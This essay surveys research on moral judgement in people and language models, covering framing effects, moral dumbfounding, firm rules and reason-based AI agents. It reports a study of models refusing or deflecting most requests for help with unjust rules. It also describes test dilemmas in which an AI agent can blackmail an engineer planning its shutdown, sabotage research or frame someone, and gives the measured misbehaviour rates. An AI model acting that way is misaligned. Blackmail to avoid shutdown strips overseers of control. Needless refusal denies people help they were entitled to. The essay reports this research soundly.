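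Sparrow accepts that people can usefully ask each other for moral advice, but thinks the value of that advice depends on who gives it. Someone who has faced a similar choice can speak with an authority that the same words wouldn't have if they were printed on a tea towel. In Sparrow's view, machines lack the kind of life that could give their words this authority, so their advice is at best like advice from a book. They also can't face dilemmas of their own, because it makes no sense to imagine a machine's life blighted by guilt or changed by forgiveness.

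A perfectly consistent app would have all these shortcomings, so Sparrow, like Keshet, doesn't rely on inconsistency to conclude that machines don't judge. His example of Adam doesn't establish that conclusion. Adam would have been just as shallow if he had telephoned the panel of ethicists and obeyed them without thinking, even though the panel would certainly have been judging. The example shows that Adam shouldn't hand over his decision, whether to people or to a machine.

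The claim about remorse is more directly about machines and more controversial. A person who felt no remorse could apparently still notice that one promise resembles another and conclude that breaking either would be wrong. Sparrow could reply that such a person would know what others call wrong without grasping its seriousness. Whether such a person is judging depends partly on whether judging requires only reaching the right answer for the right reasons, or also caring about it.

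### Reliable within limits

For many uses, people need a machine that reliably does the right thing more than they need one that is a full moral agent. Graff defines a functionally moral system as one that isn't a full moral agent but does the morally right thing reliably enough in a certain range of situations. That range can be very wide or as narrow as distributing medical resources in one hospital. Such a system doesn't need remorse or a life history. Sparrow concedes that designers can make machines whose choices have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect, but he thinks the designers or users are then the ones doing the ethics.

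Reliability in Graff's sense requires more than a good record, since a system might have acted well so far because its non-moral programming happened to favour the right options. The system must also be one that would act well in other situations people might put it in, and there must be signs that its choices come from a dependable capacity. This is close to Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of a pattern across possible situations.

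Graff doubts that a system could meet this standard across all of moral life. A healthcare robot deciding whether to alert a patient's family, for example, would have to consider whether the patient can make rational decisions and whether the relatives are overbearing, among many other things. Relationships differ in too many ways for a set of rules to cover, and a system that learns from examples may generalise from them wrongly because it doesn't share the human life in which they make sense. Graff thinks functionally moral systems may still be feasible in restricted areas of public morality, where less depends on the details of personal relationships.

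A case that Todd and Tognazzini devised as an objection to Fischer and Ravizza supports the idea that a system might judge in one domain and not in another. In the case, Tony recognises everyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. If this gap meant that Tony's deliberation didn't respond to reasons at all, he would not be responsible even for slapping Jessica, whose pain he does recognise. Todd and Tognazzini find that hard to accept. By the same reasoning, a system's failures with family quarrels wouldn't prove that it can't judge questions about hospital beds.

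Libert and colleagues' results show how uneven current systems can be. Their overall score runs from 0 to 1 and combines stability across wordings, orderly responses to rising stakes, decisiveness, and choosing correctly once extra information has settled the dilemma. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 in a scenario about a chemical leak and 0.21 in the financial firm scenario. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.98 and 0.35. The low scores may exaggerate the contrast, since splitting evenly between two defensible options lowers a system's score.

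Gemini's 0.99 also comes from a single scenario, so we can't infer that the model would do as well with a gas leak, or with a chemical leak in which the engineer asking for help was lying. Before anyone could rely on a system within a limited range of cases, they would have to find out where that range ends. They couldn't judge this from the system's fluency, because a model can write equally assured paragraphs about cases inside and outside the range.

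## Is ordinary moral thinking more consistent, or only more dogmatic?

A machine's reversals look worst to someone who assumes that people are consistent. Psychologists doubted that assumption long before chatbots existed. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people and asked participants to choose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble. When they wrote that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when they described the same outcome as 400 people dying.

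### Do experts do better?

Some philosophers reply that such experiments test amateurs, and that nobody can draw conclusions about trained philosophers without testing them. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this reply the "expertise defense".

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave moral cases in varying order to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Some cases were trolley problems. Others contrasted doing harm with failing to prevent it, and others contrasted reckless conduct that happens to kill someone with the same conduct when it hurts nobody. Order changed the judgements of all three groups by similar amounts.

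The order of the cases also changed which principles the philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine was endorsed by 62% of the philosophers who read the side-effect cases first and 46% of those who read them second.

The pair then ran a larger study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated diverting the trolley 3.2 on average when they read that case first, and 4.2 when they had just read about pushing or dropping someone into the trolley's path. The share who rated pushing and diverting as equally good or bad rose from 24%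 to 45% when pushing came first.

Wording had an even larger effect. In versions of the disease problem, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the text described how many would die, but only 32% did when it described how many would be saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took roughly twice as long over the trolley cases, but order and wording influenced them just as much as the others. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Unlike in 2012, however, the order of the cases did not affect how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect.

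The wording effect may be partly reasonable. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the certain programme more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, because the wording had less effect on people who had already answered a similar question with the opposite wording, even though the second question could be read in the same way.

The order effect may have a more creditable explanation: people are trying to keep each verdict consistent with the last. According to *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012), order affects verdicts only on acts that people normally accept, and only when the case just before involved an act they condemn. Someone who has just condemned pushing a person in front of a trolley may notice that diverting it also kills one person to save five, and adjust the second verdict to match the first. That verdict then differs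 from the one they would have given if the case had come first. A chatbot that gets each question in a new conversation has no earlier verdict to match, so this can't excuse its reversals.

In these results, whether people or machines are steadier seems to depend on which irrelevant feature the tester changes. In the experiments by Cheung and colleagues, people's answers barely depended on which action "yes" stood for, while the models' answers depended on it heavily. But professional philosophers' answers showed a 47-point gap between two wordings, which is as bad as many of the results for language models.

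### Are moral intuitions too unreliable to trust?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that framing effects, a term he uses for the influence of both order and wording, undermine a view called moral intuitionism. Intuitionists hold that some moral beliefs are justified without support from any other belief. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument in steps, roughly as follows:

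1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and we ought to know this, then we need further reasoning to justify them.
2. If framing effects influence moral intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Framing effects influence moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know this.
5. Therefore, in those circumstances, we need further reasoning to justify our moral intuitions.

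Demaree-Cotton objects to the second step. We trust our eyesight even though it sometimes misleads us, so whether to trust moral judgement depends on how likely a frame is to decide the verdict. In one of her examples, an experiment from 1996, Nick lies to Kathy about a fault in the car he is selling her. Of the participants who first read the version in which the two are strangers, 88% judged it worse to lie to a friend than to a stranger, compared with 66% of those who first read the version in which they are friends. Demaree-Cotton takes the 22-point difference as the chance that order decided a given person's answer, which leaves a 78% chance that it didn't.

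Demaree-Cotton did the same for the other studies she could find and arrived at an average of 80%. Sinnott-Armstrong's example of a clearly unjustified belief has a 45% chance of being wrong. She thinks 80% is probably good enough for initial trust, and that the burden is on Sinnott-Armstrong to show otherwise.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), which Sinnott-Armstrong co-wrote, replies that a difference between two groups doesn't give the chance that a frame decides one person's judgement. If the order pushes some people one way and others the opposite way, their changes cancel out in the group totals. When a share p of people say yes in one order and a share q in the other, the share who would change their answer can be anywhere from the difference between p and q to the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. For Nick and Kathy, that range is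 22% to 46%, and Demaree-Cotton's figure is the lowest possible one.

Testing the same people with both versions would narrow the range. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four kinds of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021) and concluded that the results strengthen the case against some moral judgements.

A second problem is that Demaree-Cotton compares the 80%, which measures stability, with a standard for error. By the f/2 bound, a 20% chance of changing one's answer guarantees only that at least 10% of answers are wrong. To guarantee the 45% error rate in Sinnott-Armstrong's example, 90% of answers would have to change, far more than any framing study has found. But stable answers can also be wrong, so the 80% doesn't mean that 80% of people's intuitions are right.

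Everyday judgements may also be subject to several frames at once. If each of three frames had an independent 20% chance of deciding the verdict, only about 51% of verdicts (0.8³) would not be decided by any of them. Demaree-Cotton raises this objection herself and answers that nobody had yet studied how frames combine.

McDonald and colleagues have the best estimate of the overall size of wording effects. They pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared a positive description, such as lives saved, with a negative one, such as lives lost. In experiments that gave each description to a different group, the average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.50, meaning that the two groups' average answers differed by half a standard deviation. If opinion is evenly divided overall, that is roughly the difference between 60% and 40% saying yes.

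Journals are more likely to publish striking results, and small studies with weak effects were suspiciously rare. When the team added 93 imaginary studies to fill the gap, the estimate fell to 0.22, or roughly 55% against 45%. About 85% of the pooled effects, by the team's own counts, came from the disease problem or a close variation, which produced larger effects than the rest. Demaree-Cotton left the original disease problem out of her survey because it asks which programme people favour, which isn't quite the same as asking what is morally right.

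How much unreliability is too much depends on the stakes, as McDonald and colleagues point out. An earlier reply, *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019), argues that even small effects would cause trouble for moral beliefs. Framing studies are a good reason to distrust a quick verdict on an unfamiliar dilemma, but they are much weaker evidence against the belief that torturing a child is wrong, because research outside ethics suggests that framing has less influence on strongly held attitudes.

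### Keeping a verdict after the reasons run out

People hold some moral verdicts very firmly but may be unable to give a reason for them. Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) reported the original experiment, and *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) describes it in detail.

In the best-known story, a brother and sister of college age decide to have sex once while travelling together. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer asked participants whether this was acceptable and challenged anyone who condemned it, pointing to the contraception if they mentioned birth defects and replying that no harm was done if they mentioned emotional damage. Many eventually said that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but knew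 that it was. The share who thought the act acceptable rose from 20% at the start to 32% at the end.

Haidt concluded that a flash of disgust produces the verdict and that people look for reasons afterwards. That would make ordinary moral thinking stable but dogmatic, since rebutting people's reasons could not change a verdict that never depended on them. But the evidence was thin. The experiment had only 31 participants, all students at one university, and the doctoral thesis *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018) points out that direct evidence for the effect was still limited to this experiment.

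Royzman and colleagues suspected that participants didn't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable its claims were, from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings' relationship would not suffer scored 25, and the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them scored 20.

They then repeated the interview with 28 other students, of whom 21 condemned the act. Nobody changed their mind when the interviewer insisted no harm had occurred or would occur. Most dropped the reasons they had given, and 15 of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong, which looks like dumbfounding. But when the researchers asked directly, all 21 said they still couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences. When 17 of them heard that their answers conflicted, they agreed they had been wrong to drop their reasons, and most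 explained that they had felt pressed to answer as if there were no harm.

Some participants had also dropped reasons that the interviewer hadn't answered. One was that the act *could* have harmed the siblings. Driving drunk is wrong even when nobody gets hurt, so a harmless outcome doesn't refute an objection about risk. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, also argue that people have reasons in these cases. Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, add that "incest is wrong" is itself a reason to condemn the siblings. Why incest is wrong is a harder question, which even moral philosophers struggle to answer.

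In their last study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reason for condemning the siblings' act. Of 53 students, 14 believed both that it was harmless and that harmless acts aren't wrong. Only four of those had condemned it. In interviews, one of the four withdrew the verdict, one gave up the principle that harmless acts aren't wrong, and one explained that "not OK" had only meant that society disapproves. The fourth kept both the verdict and the principle and couldn't reconcile them. Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53.

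One in 53 understates dogmatism, because only three of the 53 people had to choose between giving up a verdict and keeping it without reasons. One of the three kept it, but three people are too few to estimate a rate.

The other students may have believed that the siblings would suffer because they were already convinced that the act was wrong, in which case their reason depended on their verdict. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may be true of many of them. The students still had reasons, and Haidt's evidence doesn't show that they judged without any. But the study mainly tested whether students had reasons, not whether they would give up the verdict if those reasons failed.

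### How people change their minds

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar argue that people often revise a moral verdict because they notice that it clashes with their verdict on a similar case. They call this moral consistency reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* presents their account as an optimistic response to the evidence of confused moral thinking.

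Their main example, retold by Paulo (2019) in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, comes from Nazi-occupied Norway. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter on the run, collapsed at a family's door, snow-blind and close to death. The family began to nurse him, but the Nazis would murder them if they found him there. The mother reluctantly concluded that they had to give him up. Her son Marius then asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the one in hiding. The thought of handing over Marius repelled her, and she could find no relevant difference between the two young men, so the family decided to do everything they could to save Jan.

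She didn't need a general principle for this. Campbell and Kumar say that two responses are practically inconsistent if they would lead to incompatible actions were the cases one and the same. Paulo illustrates the process in five steps with Peter Singer's argument about famine:

1. A person feels at once that they must save a child drowning in a nearby pond, even at the cost of a new suit, but that they may buy luxuries instead of feeding a starving child abroad.
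2. On reflection, the person notices that the cases are alike and the verdicts are not, and looks for a difference, such as distance.
3. If distance doesn't seem to matter, the person feels uncomfortable about the inconsistency and wants to remove it.
4. The person either gives up the less secure verdict or looks for another difference, such as the many other people who could help the starving child.
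5. The person tests the new difference on a new case. Singer puts other people around the pond, all doing nothing. If the person would still have to save the drowning child, the presence of others makes no difference, and the process begins again.

People have personal and social motives to go through this. Most dislike feeling that they lack integrity, and other people stop trusting them if their moral reactions are unpredictable. A chatbot in a new conversation has no comparable reputation to protect, though its maker does.

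There is some evidence that such reasoning changes minds. Kumar and May describe an experiment in which people at first agreed strongly that one should do whatever saves the most lives, but agreed less after reading a case like Foot's, about killing one person for organs to save five. In another experiment, students who studied an argument against eating factory-farmed meat bought slightly more meatless meals in the following weeks. The effects on behaviour are small, and professional ethicists are no more likely than other people to vote, return library books or give to charity.

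Kumar and May also tell the story of Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, notorious for picketing military funerals. She left in 2012 after friends she had made on Twitter patiently pointed out inconsistencies in her beliefs. She credits their arguments, but also says she listened because they were friendly. Such accounts are suggestive, but as Kumar and May warn, people aren't very good at knowing why they changed their minds.

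Someone who notices a clash between two verdicts may still not know which one to give up. Marius's mother could have answered that the family in Oslo should hand him over too, and she would have been just as consistent. Paulo adds that the comparison worked partly because the family saw Jan as a fellow Norwegian. If they had seen him as an outsider, they might never have felt the inconsistency. Comparing cases makes people open to reasons, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results suggest that the order of the cases can matter too. If people adjust their second verdict to fit the first, whichever case they happened to meet first can decide the outcome.

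### In defence of firm rules

Hare, who used universalizability to test moral judgements, thought it would be a mistake for human beings to reconsider every case on its merits. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he distinguished two levels of thinking. At the critical level, one works out what is best in a particular case using all the facts. Hare imagined an archangel who could always do this instantly and without bias. At the intuitive level, one follows fairly simple principles, learned through upbringing and backed by firm feelings, such as guilt about breaking a promise. He called people who can do only this "proles". He thought real people can do both to some extent, and should use critical thinking mainly to choose principles and settle conflicts between them.

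Most moral decisions leave little time for gathering facts, and people who look for exceptions tend to find them where they benefit. Suppose that breaking a promise is right in 5% of the cases in which somebody is tempted to do it. A person who always keeps promises will be wrong in 5% of these cases. A second person judges each case separately and recognises 80% of the real exceptions, but also sees an exception in a share a of the other cases. This person's error rate is

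0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95a = 1% + 0.95a,

which is below 5% only if a is less than about 4.2%. Anyone who stands to gain from breaking promises could easily exceed that, even while thinking quite carefully. (The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If keeping the promise would cost a life, a few false exceptions may be a price worth paying.)

Firm rules reduce this danger but don't remove it. Kumar and May observe that people can read a principle strictly when they want to condemn somebody and loosely when they want to excuse themselves. For example, someone who accepts a rule against lying can still decide that their own remark was only tactful.

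Hare's defence covers someone who refuses to reopen a rule under pressure but would revise it for good reasons in a calmer moment. It doesn't cover a dogmatist, who would never revise it. The two can behave identically for years, so telling them apart requires finding out whether any argument or experience would lead them to change the rule.

### Stability and responsiveness

A judge's answers can be stable without being responsive to reasons, and vice versa. Suppose a tester asks four judges whether someone may break a promise to meet a friend. In one version the person wants to stay in and watch television, and in the other a child needs to get to hospital. The tester words each version in two ways without changing the facts. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each judge excuses the person under each wording.

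| | Wording makes no difference | Wording makes a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons make a difference | Careful judge: television 0 and 0, hospital 100 and 100 | Impressionable judge: television 10 and 40, hospital 60 and 90 |
| Reasons make no difference | Dogmatist: television 0 and 0, hospital 0 and 0 | Erratic judge: television 20 and 70, hospital 20 and 70 |

The careful judge and the dogmatist would both pass a robustness test, while the impressionable judge contradicts itself between wordings 42% of the time. But the impressionable judge can still be more accurate than the dogmatist. If television is a bad excuse, a child's emergency is a good one, and both versions are equally common, the impressionable judge is right 75% of the time, while the dogmatist and the erratic judge are right half the time.

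That depends on how common the emergencies are. If only 5% of the cases involve a hospital, the dogmatist is right 95% of the time and the impressionable judge still only 75%. This is Hare's point about firm rules in another form. Dogmatism can go unnoticed for so long because it works very well in ordinary circumstances.

Most of the philosophers in the 2015 study were probably impressionable judges. On average, participants rated pushing someone as worse than diverting the trolley, a distinction that many moral theories support, but the order of the cases also affected their ratings. Only the careful judge could be fully reason-sensitive, and only if it isn't merely reacting to the word "hospital".

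### Models that will not help with unjust rules

Chatbots can also show a rigidity that resembles dogmatism. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models distinguish rules that deserve obedience from rules that don't. They had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,290 requests from users seeking help getting around a rule. In a control group, the rule was fair and properly applied. In the others, the rule came from someone with no right to impose it, its content was unjust or absurd, someone applied it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, employers, landlords, schools and families. One example is a housing policy that discriminates by family status.

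Automated checks removed cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, or in which the user's plan involved a separate wrong such as forgery. Eighteen configurations of models from seven families answered the requests. GPT-5.4 then classified each answer as giving practical help, refusing outright, or offering sympathy and alternatives without doing what the user had asked. It also recorded whether the answer discussed the objection to the rule. Its labels for whether an answer helped closely matched those of two human reviewers.

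The models helped in 24.6% of the cases with a defective rule and 4.2% of the control cases, so they refused or deflected about three-quarters of the requests that Pattison and colleagues thought deserved help. When the researchers excluded requests for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, the models still declined 59.6% of the time.

Models differed widely. The five GPT-5.4 configurations helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of the requests about defective rules, and reasoning before answering made almost no difference to the full-sized model. Grok 4 helped with 58.0%, but also with 33.5% of the requests to get around fair rules. Pattison and colleagues conclude that Grok helps more often but is no better at telling defective rules from fair ones. That is slightly unfair, since the gap between its two rates is 24.5 points, a little larger than the average of about 20. Still, helping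 with a third of the requests to get around fair rules does not show good judgement. The researchers thought that Claude and Gemini did best, though no model helped often with defective rules and rarely with fair ones.

The models often seemed to recognize what was wrong with the rule. In cases with a defective rule, 57.5% of answers considered the objection to it, as did 56.5% of the answers that declined to help. The true figures are probably lower, because GPT-5.4 judged that answers had considered the objection more often than human reviewers did. Even so, many answers discussed whether the rule should be obeyed and then declined to help.

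"Blind" is therefore too strong a word for many of these refusals. Declining to help is also different from making a moral judgement, since a lawyer may think a law unjust and still not help a client break it. A chatbot has only the user's account and can't check it, and whatever policy it follows will also apply to people who invent a similar story. By the reasoning behind Hare's firm rules, a developer could defend a general reluctance to help even though some users with a just complaint would be refused. Suggesting a formal complaint, which counts here as failing to help, may sometimes be the best advice.

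This defence works only if somebody weighed the consequences and chose the policy because of them. If the reluctance is a side effect of training models to avoid anything that resembles wrongdoing, it is closer to dogmatism. The study can't show which it is. About 70% of the unhelpful answers appeared to mention some harm apart from breaking the rule, but Pattison and colleagues think their method found such harms too readily. The fair and unfair rules also appeared in different stories. A study could show more clearly whether injustice affects the answer by describing the same rule, user and request twice and changing only the fact that makes the rule unjust.

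### Learning verdicts without their grounds

Many systems learn morality from people's verdicts. Delphi's crowd workers did not have to justify their judgements, and the people who rate chatbot answers often indicate only which they prefer. What a system learns depends on which rules fit these verdicts.

Suppose a thousand training examples are about breaking rules. In 990 the rule is reasonable and people call the act wrong, and in 10 the rule is unjust and they call it acceptable. A system that learns "breaking rules is wrong" will match 99% of the verdicts. A system that learns "breaking rules is wrong unless the rule is unjust" will match all of them, but this 1% advantage disappears if people disagree about the unjust rules or if the examples include none. Nobody could then tell the two systems apart until someone asked about an unjust rule.

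A system that learns from popular verdicts can also learn popular mistakes. If a developer labelled each version of the disease problem with the philosophers' majority choice, the gamble would be the right answer when the text counts deaths, because 79% favoured it, and the wrong answer when the text counts survivors, because 32% did. To score perfectly, a system would have to reverse its answer whenever the wording changed. Some of the philosophers would have given the same answer both times, but the majority labels don't show this, so the system would be less consistent than many of the people it learned from.

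People also absorb many of their verdicts as children, long before they can understand the reasons. But later somebody may ask them why, or present them with a case like Marius's, and they feel uncomfortable if they can't defend their answer. Training that rewards each verdict separately contains nothing like this. According to Pattison and colleagues, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argued in 2025 that current methods of aligning models produce only "shallow behavioral dispositions", without a real capacity to deliberate about what one ought to do.

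That may underestimate what models learn elsewhere. Their first stage of training includes many arguments about unjust laws and justified exceptions, which is presumably why they could discuss the defects of so many rules in the refusal study. A later stage that rewards only the final answer can teach a model to refuse whether or not those arguments apply.

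## Can a system be built or trained to judge by reasons?

Lazar defines an aligned agent, human or machine, as one that "responds appropriately to the reasons that apply to it". Rewarding a system only for its verdicts may not produce such an agent, because the system can learn to give the rewarded verdicts without learning the reasons for them. Some researchers therefore write moral reasons into the machine as explicit rules and compute its verdicts from them. *Causal Anticipation for Reason-Based AI Alignment* (Muskalla, 2025) describes their aim as an agent that does the right thing, in permissible ways, for the right reasons. Others train language models on explanations as well as answers.

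### Reasons as rules that can be defeated

Horty, who devised the reason model of precedent, also developed a general logic of reasons in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). He treats a reason as a default rule, written X → Y, in which the fact X supports the conclusion Y unless something stronger defeats it. In ordinary logic, "if X then Y" forces Y whenever X is true, so two rules with incompatible conclusions produce a contradiction when both apply. A stronger default rule can defeat a weaker one without making it false.

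A default theory consists of some facts, some rules and a ranking of the rules by priority. Suppose Nora has promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way she sees a stranger drowning. She can't do both. Her theory has two rules:

- promised to meet the friend → meet the friend
- stranger drowning → rescue the stranger

To work out what she ought to do, we pick a set of rules for her to act on and ask which rules are binding given that choice. A rule is binding if it is triggered, not conflicted and not defeated. It is triggered if its condition holds, conflicted if acting on the chosen rules would rule out its conclusion, and defeated if a triggered rule with higher priority has an incompatible conclusion. If the binding rules are exactly the ones we picked, the choice is acceptable, and Horty calls the set a proper scenario.

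| Rules Nora acts on | Binding rules, no priority | Binding rules, rescue has priority |
|---|---|---|
| neither | both | rescue |
| promise | promise | none |
| rescue | rescue | rescue |
| both | none | none |

Without a priority, the second and third rows both pass, so under the theory Nora may either keep her promise or save the stranger. Once rescue has priority, only the third row passes, so she ought to save the stranger.

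The promise doesn't prevail, but its rule is still triggered, so the logic distinguishes a reason that is outweighed from one that never counted. A promise made at knifepoint is harder to represent. Horty's full theory has rules that can exclude other rules or change their priority. The AI systems described below use a simpler version with fixed priorities, so someone would have to write the exception into the rule about promises.

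### An agent that learns its reasons

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) adds this logic to a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent must carry a parcel across a narrow bridge as fast as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent moves onto a part of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water.

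The reward covers only the delivery. A separate module removes forbidden moves before the agent chooses, and it works as follows:

1. The environment supplies the morally relevant facts as labels, such as "person drowning" or "person on the bridge".
2. The module finds the rules that these facts trigger and checks whether any move is compatible with all of them.
3. It uses Horty's logic to find the acceptable sets of rules. If there are several, it picks one at random.
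4. It permits only moves that could be the first step in fulfilling every obligation in that set, and the agent chooses among them.
5. If the agent's move violates an obligation, a "moral judge", which can be a person or another program, states what the agent should have done and why.
6. The module adds this reason as a rule, if it is new, and ranks it above all the rules it has just acted on.

Suppose the agent has learned to wait for people on the bridge and to rescue people from the water, but has not learned which takes priority. Somebody on the bridge is blocking the way to a drowning person. If the module happens to pick the rule about waiting, it forbids the move towards the water, so the agent waits. The judge objects that the agent should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. The module then ranks rescuing above waiting, and the agent will attempt the rescue whenever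 the same conflict arises.

Given correct labels, this agent is reason-sensitive by design, since its obligations change because the labels change. With a language model, by contrast, researchers have to find out whether a stated reason influenced the verdict. But before the judge corrects it, the agent would treat two identical emergencies differently half the time. It chooses at random because it has no ranking yet, not because it judges both options acceptable.

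The last step of the procedure can also produce the wrong ranking. Suppose the agent rescues a swimmer in silence because it has one rule about rescuing people and another about keeping quiet near a sleeping baby. The judge objects that it should have shouted to warn someone about a slippery path. The agent could have shouted while rescuing the swimmer, so the warning conflicted only with keeping quiet, but the module ranks warnings above both rules. If the agent later has to choose between warning a walker about the path and saving a swimmer, it will leave the swimmer to drown. The reason model of precedent avoids this error because it ranks the winning reason above only the factors that supported the other side.

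Contradictory feedback causes a different problem. Suppose one judge teaches the agent to put rescuing above waiting, and another then objects to a rescue and teaches it the reverse. Horty's logic doesn't allow two rules to outrank each other. If the module applied his definitions anyway, each rule would defeat the other and neither would bind the agent. It would then be free to ignore the drowning person, push the other person off the bridge and deliver its parcel. Baum and colleagues recognise that human judges may be inconsistent and leave the problem to future work.

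Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a first version and tested it in simulated bridge worlds. The agent learned its obligations from feedback and then acted on them. However, the feedback came from a program with handwritten rules. The experiments therefore show that, when feedback is consistent, an agent can recover reasons that somebody has already written down.

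They don't show that the reasons are good ones. In Baum and colleagues' example, the agent learns to put rescuing first, so it will push a person off the bridge to reach someone who is drowning. Dargasz thinks this is arguably sound moral reasoning. Many people who reject pushing the stranger in the trolley problem would disagree, although here the agent might be able to pull both people out afterwards. A judge who shared their view would teach the opposite priority, and the agent would follow it just as reliably. Baum and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of what is right in such a dilemma and require only that the agent's reasons support what it does.

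### Why not reward the agent for being moral?

A simpler method is to give the agent points for good acts and take points away for bad ones. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that a single number hides the differences between moral considerations. If a move earns −3, we can't tell from the number whether it broke a promise, hurt someone or did a little of both, and the agent can justify its choices only by the fact that they earned the most reward.

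A reward can also represent a bad moral theory as easily as a good one. One of Knoks and Slavkovik's examples is a 2016 thought experiment by David Abel and colleagues, in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. The agent learns to ask a companion first and then do whichever earns the reward. Abel and colleagues call this policy sensible, but Knoks and Slavkovik point out that in one of the two possible worlds it makes killing three people the right thing to do.

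Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use a separate reward for each value and rank the values in a fixed order. The agent maximises the highest value first, then the next. This keeps different considerations apart, but their relative importance can't change from case to case. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a dinner date, but buying a child an ice cream usually doesn't. A fixed order that puts children's welfare above promises gets the second case wrong.

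The same objection applies to Baum and colleagues' agent if it ranks "someone is in need" above "I promised". Its developers can reduce the problem by splitting the first rule into one for danger to life and one for minor needs, and ranking each separately. But each distinction requires another rule and probably another correction from the judge. Knoks and Slavkovik think most work on moral reinforcement learning neglects the philosophical literature on reasons, and they list Faroldi's *Reasons-based artificial agents* (2026) among the few exceptions.

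### Who recognises the facts?

Baum and colleagues assume that the agent receives the morally relevant facts as labels and already knows which moves count as rescuing or waiting. In real situations, a system has to work out these facts from what people say and do.

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, extend the design to language models. A moral module works out which kinds of action are permissible, the language model chooses a specific action of a permitted kind, and a guard blocks actions outside those kinds. Their example is a therapy chatbot whose initial rules are to protect sensitive data and follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The privacy rule covers the patient's location, so the chatbot does nothing. A human adviser objects that it should have reported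 a foreseeable risk of harm, and the module adds a rule to report such risks, which outranks the privacy rule. If the chatbot then tries to call for help, the guard can check that it has chosen an emergency number.

That patient stated the danger explicitly, but another might write only "I won't need Thursday's appointment". A language model would probably have to decide whether this message indicates a risk, and its answer could vary with the wording. Suppose a verdict depends on three facts, and the system recognises each of them in 95% of wordings. If its errors are independent, it will get all three right in about 86% of wordings (0.95³), even if its later reasoning is flawless.

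The explicit rules can also conflict. In a later version of the case, the patient adds "please do not intervene", which sets the rule about reporting harm against the rule about the patient's wishes, and nobody has ranked the two. Jahn and colleagues leave the choice to the language model, which could estimate how serious the danger is. But this means the explicit rules don't settle the hardest moral decision in the example. The case is an illustration rather than an experiment, and a full evaluation of the design is still to come.

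### Teaching language models the reasons

A language model can already find many moral considerations in ordinary prose, so its developers don't have to label the facts by hand. But they give up the guarantee that those considerations determine the verdict.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used three fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can pursue its goal or protect itself by doing something unethical. In one, the agent learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. In the other two, it can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials on average. The table shows the results of different kinds of further training. A token is a word or part of a word.

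| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 22% |
| cases like the test, with good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| the same kind of cases, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| more of these reasoned cases | about 85 million | about 1% |
| advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, a person faces the dilemma and the model only talks to them, so this training resembles the test much less than the other kinds do. It still worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases like the test. It also produced the best overall score on a broader automated audit, whereas training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

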